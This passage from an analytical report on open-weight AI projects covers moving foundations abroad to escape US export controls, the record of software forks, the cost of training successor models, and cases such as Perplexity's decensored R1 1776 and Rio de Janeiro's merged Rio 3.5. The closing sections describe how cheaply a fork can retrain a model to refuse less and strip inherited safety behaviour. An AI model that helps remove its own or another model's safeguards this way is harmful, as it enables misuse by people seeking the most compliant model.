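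| Remains | American hosting, dollar payments and chips | The project can replace some hosts more easily than its chips |
| Remains | Claims about past conduct | Creditors can challenge a transfer meant to avoid them |
| Remains | EU and Chinese rules | These follow the market |
| New | Swiss sanctions and export controls | Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022 |
| New | Disclosure of some members' identities | Contributors who use pseudonyms may be unable to join |
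| New | Exports to the foundation itself | An American who sends it unreleased weights is exporting them |
| New | No First Amendment claim of its own | American contributors would have to sue instead |

RISC-V International warns individuals applying for membership that it must give the Swiss government details such as their names and addresses. In a 2020 case about health charities, the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A foundation that moved abroad would therefore give up the First Amendment claim Daniel Bernstein made about his encryption code, although its American programmers could still bring it for their own work.

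Moving a foundation to a neutral country can also make advanced chips harder to get. The AI Diffusion Rule, now repealed, would have given nearly unrestricted access to 18 close allies, including Belgium but not Switzerland. It would also have controlled some powerful closed models that foreigners trained abroad on American-designed chips, so training outside the United States might not have exempted the weights.

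Moving only the legal seat would gain the non-profit little. To publish a model against the US government's wishes, it would also need staff outside the United States who could train and release the model without American help, a host not subject to American law, and enough chips to train the next model. This is possible for an 8-billion-parameter model, because the $1 million of computing power it needs is available in several countries. The OpenClaw Foundation, which describes itself as neutral, would remain exposed to the US government through OpenAI even if it moved to Switzerland.

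### A test of the insurance policy

No US government order has yet tested the protection Redmond sought by basing the RISC-V association in Switzerland. If the Commerce Department required Americans to obtain a licence to work with Chinese companies on RISC-V, the association might lose its American engineers, its Linux Foundation services or half its fees. It would be encouraging if the next version of the standard still appeared on time, but a Delaware body might have managed that too. A fair test would compare the association with an American standards group under the same order. If the American group had to expel its Chinese members and the Swiss one kept them, being based in Switzerland would have made a difference.

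For AI, the most informative event would be a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, sent to an American developer that planned to publish its model's weights but had not yet done so. A relocated project with an equally capable model would then have to decide whether to release it. If it did, researchers could check a year later whether its American maintainers had left, whether its host still offered the files, and whether anyone would still rent it 1,000 chips.

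## Whether a fork can continue an AI project

A foundation can move only if its board agrees. Contributors who cannot get that agreement can still fork the project, as programmers have done with ordinary software for decades.

### The record in ordinary software

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, reviewed about 1,500 English Wikipedia pages found in an August 2011 search for forks. They counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own copy of the code, its own website and tools, and a different group of developers. Of 235 candidates, 220 qualified.

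Technical disagreements were the main reason for 60 of the forks, and 44 took over software whose developers had stopped work or seemed about to. Another 29 began because developers wanted the community to have more say, and 24 because of legal issues, such as licence disputes or changes to comply with a law. Robles and González-Barahona classified the outcomes of 218 forks.

| Outcome by 2011 | Forks | Share |
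|---|---|---|
| Both versions still active | 95 | 43.6% |
| Only the fork still active | 65 | 29.8% |
| Only the original still active | 30 | 13.8% |
| Neither still active | 19 | 8.7% |
| The two merged again | 7 | 3.2% |
| Other | 2 | 0.9% |

The 65 cases in which only the fork survived include all 44 takeovers. Excluding takeovers, the fork was still active in 116 of 174 cases, or two-thirds.

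That share is probably too high, because few people write Wikipedia articles about forks that die within a month. A project also counted as active if it had shown any activity since mid-2010, so the twenty or so forks that began after that date passed almost automatically. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), a later study of abandoned projects on GitHub, concludes that developers rarely use forks to continue failed projects. The median project had 400 copies, but even the most popular copy usually attracted little interest. Most copies never become forks in the stricter sense, with a name and developers of their own, but those that do have a reasonable chance of lasting.

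### Four disputes

The reasons for leaving, and the money behind the people who left, differed a good deal in four well-known cases.

| Fork | What set it off | Who left | Who paid | Did the sides reunite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice, from the office software OpenOffice.org (2010) | Oracle bought Sun, which owned the project, and contributors feared neglect | Many developers outside Oracle | Novell, Red Hat and Canonical, plus individual donors | No |
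| io.js, from Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers (2014) | Slow releases and control by one company, Joyent | Most of the active core contributors | Mainly the contributors' employers | Yes, in 2015 |
| Valkey, from the database Redis (2024) | The company behind Redis dropped its open-source licence | Many regular contributors from outside the company | Amazon, Google, Oracle and other companies | No |
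| Lix and Aux, from Nix and NixOS (2024) | A military sponsor, moderation and the founder's influence | Some long-standing contributors | Mostly volunteers | No, but the original project changed its governance |

LibreOffice's founders invited Oracle to join them and hand over the OpenOffice.org name, but Oracle refused. The founders then needed €50,000 in capital to set up a German foundation, and donors gave it in eight days. Oracle stopped commercial development in 2011 and gave the code and name to the Apache Software Foundation, where a small group still maintains OpenOffice. Most of the developers work on LibreOffice, but many people still download OpenOffice because they know its name.

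The io.js contributors returned to Node.js because they got what they had asked for. Joyent agreed to hand Node.js to a foundation, which adopted much of the fork's governance, and a joint version appeared in September 2015. Valkey, a fork of Redis, began eight days after Redis announced its licence change. Redis also made a concession, offering an open-source licence again in May 2025, but by then Valkey had the support of large cloud companies and stayed separate. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) notes that few such licence changes have led to a fork, so Valkey should not be taken as typical.

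The NixOS dispute is the closest of the four to an argument over an alignment policy, because much of it concerned who should benefit from the work. Nix is a tool for building and installing software, and NixOS is a version of Linux based on it. Contributors objected when Anduril, a weapons company, sponsored the community's conferences. In April 2024 an open letter asked the founder, Eelco Dolstra, to leave the foundation's board. He left, and contributors elected a steering committee that autumn. But the project's moderators resigned in September 2025, accusing the committee of interfering with their work.

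Lix replaced only the Nix tool. Its users still depend on the main project for more than 100,000 packages and hundreds of terabytes of prebuilt software. Aux set out to replace the whole system but has not become a serious rival. Volunteers could maintain a tool, but they struggled to duplicate an expensive shared service that thousands of people kept up to date, and an AI project is more like that service.

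### Why a model is harder to continue

A volunteer can fix a fault in LibreOffice in an evening, and the maintainers can add that fix to everyone else's, so hundreds of small contributions make a better program. A model's weights do not improve this way, because contributors can supply data, code and tests, but someone has to pay for a training run to use them. Developers can sometimes combine the strengths of closely related models by averaging their weights, but this recombines training that somebody has already paid for.

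An unchanged model also becomes outdated faster than most programs. An office suite that receives only security fixes can remain useful for ten years. A language model has no information more recent than its training data, and within a year or so a better free model will usually be available.

What a fork can do depends on what the original project published. OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models, is a good example of a project that published a lot.

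| Part | Fork of a typical open-weight model | Fork of OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | Seldom | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes |
| Code for preparing data and training | Usually incomplete | Yes |
| Records of the training run | A summary at most | Detailed logs |
| Chips, money and staff | No | No |

Checkpoints let a fork's developers resume training from a point before the original developers made a choice they disagree with. If the hypothetical non-profit added a disputed set of documents in the last trillion tokens of training, the fork's developers could start from the checkpoint before those documents and train on a different trillion tokens. With only the final weights, they would have to train the model further to counteract the documents' influence, which might not fully work.

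The training data take much longer to copy than the weights. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the hypothetical model's 16-gigabyte weights file downloads in about two minutes. The model's 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, fill 60 terabytes and take about five and a half days. A fork should copy the data before it needs them, because the foundation or its host could withdraw the dataset, as happened with Books3. A fork that republishes the data also takes on the original project's disputes with authors and publishers.

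### The cost of a successor

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the rule of thumb gives

chip-hours = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600).

At $2 per chip-hour, a fork of the 8-billion-parameter model would face these bills:

| Work | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the released model | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 | 33 | $67 |
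| Update it with newer text | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 3,300 | $6,700 |
| Repeat the last part of training from a checkpoint | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 33,000 | $67,000 |
| Train a successor from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 500,000 | $1 million |

The EU would count only the last of these as enough work to make the fork a new provider under its one-third test.

DeepSeek's figures for V3, the model on which it later built R1, provide a check on the estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 2.3 million chip-hours, or $4.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at the same price of $2 per chip-hour. The formula's estimate is therefore about a fifth too low, which is close enough for planning.

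DeepSeek's figure and the table above both leave out earlier research and experiments. The table also leaves out failed runs, data and salaries. Suppose the fork employs five engineers at $200,000 each and uses as much computing power for experiments and failures as for the final run. If the work takes a year, its first successor costs $3 million, excluding data. A fully open parent reduces this cost because the fork can reuse a recipe that works instead of rediscovering it. Salaries are an even larger share of the cost of the fine-tune, where an engineer who spends a month choosing examples and checking the results costs about 250 times as much as the computing power.

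Training costs rise with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. An 80-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would need $10 million of computing power. Training it on ten times as much text would cost $100 million, assuming the developers could find that much worth using. Memory becomes a problem even for fine-tuning. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so training the hypothetical model takes 128 gigabytes, which fits on two large chips. A 397-billion-parameter model needs 6.4 terabytes, or about 80 chips. Developers can avoid most of this memory use by training only a small set of added parameters, though that limits how much they can change the model.

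A fork also has to find someone willing to rent it the chips, and American rules may prevent this if the fork is based in China. If it is short of chips, it could pool them from several owners. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about a twelfth of the compute in the hypothetical run. But the contributors supplied data-centre chips, not home computers.

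A good reputation may help developers raise money more than a good copy of a project would. In 2024 several of the researchers behind the image model Stable Diffusion, who had left the company Stability AI, founded Black Forest Labs with $31 million from investors and released a new model, FLUX.1. They trained FLUX.1 as a different model rather than forking Stable Diffusion, but their move is the closest parallel in AI to the developers' departure from OpenOffice.org. They took mostly their own expertise with them.

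### R1 1776

National rules on what a model may say have led to at least one fork. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity did not need permission because DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* describes how Perplexity's staff began with about 300 subjects they believed China censored. They used these to build a multilingual detector, which picked out 40,000 relevant user prompts. They then collected factual answers and trained the model on them.

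The computing for such a job can be very cheap. If the 40,000 answers averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about six chip-hours, or $12, by the rule of thumb. Perplexity would have needed far more than one chip to hold the model, and the experts' time certainly cost more than $12. But Perplexity did not have to repeat the training, for which DeepSeek had already paid millions of dollars.

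eWeek gives an example of the change. Asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. The retrained model discussed the risks to Nvidia, including Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports a wider test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also found that the retrained model did about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

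These tests do not establish the model card's claim that the answers are "unbiased, accurate, and factual", because a model can answer every question directly and still get the facts wrong. Perplexity also chose the training subjects and the test questions, so a model that scores high may not do as well on subjects the company's experts missed.

An outside study suggests that some of the old behaviour remained. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues used a program to search for subjects that models refuse to discuss. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 did well in its original form, but a compressed copy, which stored its numbers less precisely to save memory, again refused in ways that matched the Chinese government's positions. Many people run large models in compressed form, so a fork should test those copies too.

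R1 1776 shows that a company can quickly remove one government's restrictions from a model, but it is poor evidence that a fork can keep a project going. Perplexity withdrew the model from its own developer service in August 2025 and does not appear to have built a successor, though anyone with the weights can still run the model.

### Rio's model

In April 2026, Rio de Janeiro's municipal technology company, IplanRio, presented Rio 3 Open, a family of six MIT-licensed models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) said the city wanted to develop its own AI "without depending on foreign platforms" and to process sensitive information in Brazil.

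In mid-June the city published a much larger model, Rio 3.5 Open, with 397 billion parameters. Its page named Qwen as the starting point. Within days the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI objected that the model was mostly its own Nex-N2-Pro, which the page did not mention. On GitHub, a user called 00INDEX, writing for Nex-AGI, gave the supposed recipe for every number in the file:

Rio = 0.6 × Nex + 0.4 × Qwen.

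If this is right, the difference between Rio and Qwen should be a fixed fraction of the difference between Nex and Qwen throughout the model. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), Nex-AGI found that the fraction was between 0.57 and 0.59 in each part tested, and that the two sets of differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 out of a possible 1. Two teams that had separately retrained Qwen would be very unlikely to change billions of numbers in such similar ways.

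IplanRio soon confirmed the merge. The corrected page, Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, apologises and says that staff uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of a final version they had trained further on a stronger model's output. That may be true, but no one could tell how much work the city had added without the final weights. AkitaOnRails found it hard to dismiss the episode as an operational slip.

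Merging itself takes almost no computing. For each parameter, a program does two multiplications and one addition, about 1.2 trillion operations in all, or roughly as many as training the same model on a dozen tokens. IplanRio defended the method as efficient and fiscally responsible in a statement that *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reproduces. The argument has some merit, because a city has no obvious reason to pay for training that others have given away. AkitaOnRails cites a cost of R$500,000, roughly $100,000, for the previous generation. Training a model of Rio 3.5's design from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $2.1 million in computing.

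The city's mistake was leaving out the credit. Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen both use the Apache licence, which allows merging but requires people who pass on the result to include the licence and keep the existing notices. Someone else has since published a compressed copy of the Rio weights, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, that credits both Nex-AGI and Qwen and carries the Apache label. The city removed many of the original files from its page but could not remove that copy.

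The city announced the aim behind Rio 3.5 ten weeks before the American order of 12 June against Anthropic's models, so the order cannot explain the project, although Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret Rio 3.5 as a response to it. The order may have affected how the city timed or advertised the release, since developers can produce a merge in a few days.

Rio gained a model that it can run on Brazilian computers whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but not the ability to produce the next one. Most of Rio 3.5's improvement over Qwen probably came from Nex-AGI's training. In AkitaOnRails's programming test, Qwen scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83, though the test was a single task and did not include Rio 3.5. If Alibaba and Nex-AGI stopped publishing their models, IplanRio would need another supplier or a much larger budget.

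### Does the fork keep the alignment policy?

An alignment policy binds the people who adopted it, so a fork's developers can ignore it. They still inherit whatever behaviour the original project trained into the weights, and how much of that behaviour they keep depends on how they continue the project.

A fork that publishes the weights unchanged keeps the model's refusals and opinions, except any that depended on a system prompt the fork has deleted. A fork can retrain the model to remove a chosen behaviour, as Perplexity did, but this can leave others that nobody looked for. If the original project filtered hazardous subjects out of its training data, the fork's model lacks that knowledge until someone adds it. To apply its own policy from the beginning, a fork has to train a model from scratch, which requires the data and the $1 million.

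Merging models can preserve behaviour by accident. Nex-AGI removed the system prompt that told Rio 3.5 to call itself Rio, then asked the model 120 times who it was. Nex was named in 95 of the answers and Rio in none. A model that still identifies as its parent may well also retain the parent's reticence about politics. Neither the city's launch announcement nor its corrected model page sets out a policy on how the model should behave, so users have no standard to check it against.

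Forking also favours people who want fewer restrictions. If some of the hypothetical non-profit's contributors think the model refuses too much, then for $67 and some skilled work they can publish a version that refuses less. Contributors who think it refuses too little can publish a stricter version for the same cost, but the original remains available to anyone whose requests the stricter one refuses. The stricter fork might still be useful, for example if hospitals or schools preferred it, but it would not reduce the danger from people who look for the most compliant model.

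So contributors who worry about misuse can gain more by arguing before release than by leaving afterwards. If they also train and test the model, they have more influence, because the board would struggle to produce the next version without them.

### Following forks from the start

R1 1776 and Rio 3.5 are too few and too recent to show how long model forks last. Researchers could avoid the bias in a list taken from Wikipedia by recording every fork of a well-known model when the fork's developers announce it, including forks that soon disappear. To decide what counts as a fork, they could apply Robles and González-Barahona's test of a new name, separate infrastructure and different developers, which would exclude most of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face.

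After three years, the researchers would check whether each fork had published a second generation and where its weights came from. A fork that trained its own successor has continued the project, while one that retrained the parent's latest release is still following the parent, even if its name and politics differ. They should also record who paid, how many of the original developers took part, and what happened to the alignment policy. Download counts would be a poor substitute for this information. Rio 3.5's page showed about 191,000 downloads in one month while it carried an apology for uploading the wrong file.

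An especially useful study would compare forks of fully open models, such as OLMo, with similarly funded forks of open-weight models. If access to the data matters as much as the cost calculation suggests, more of the OLMo forks should reach a second generation. If neither group does, the obstacles are probably money and staff, and publishing the data will not by itself make a project independent of its founders.

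If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, forks would face a harsher test. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen, so several well-funded teams would lose their source of new weights at once. Some might train successors themselves, perhaps together. Others would probably switch to another company's weights, which would keep their services running but leave them dependent on a new supplier.
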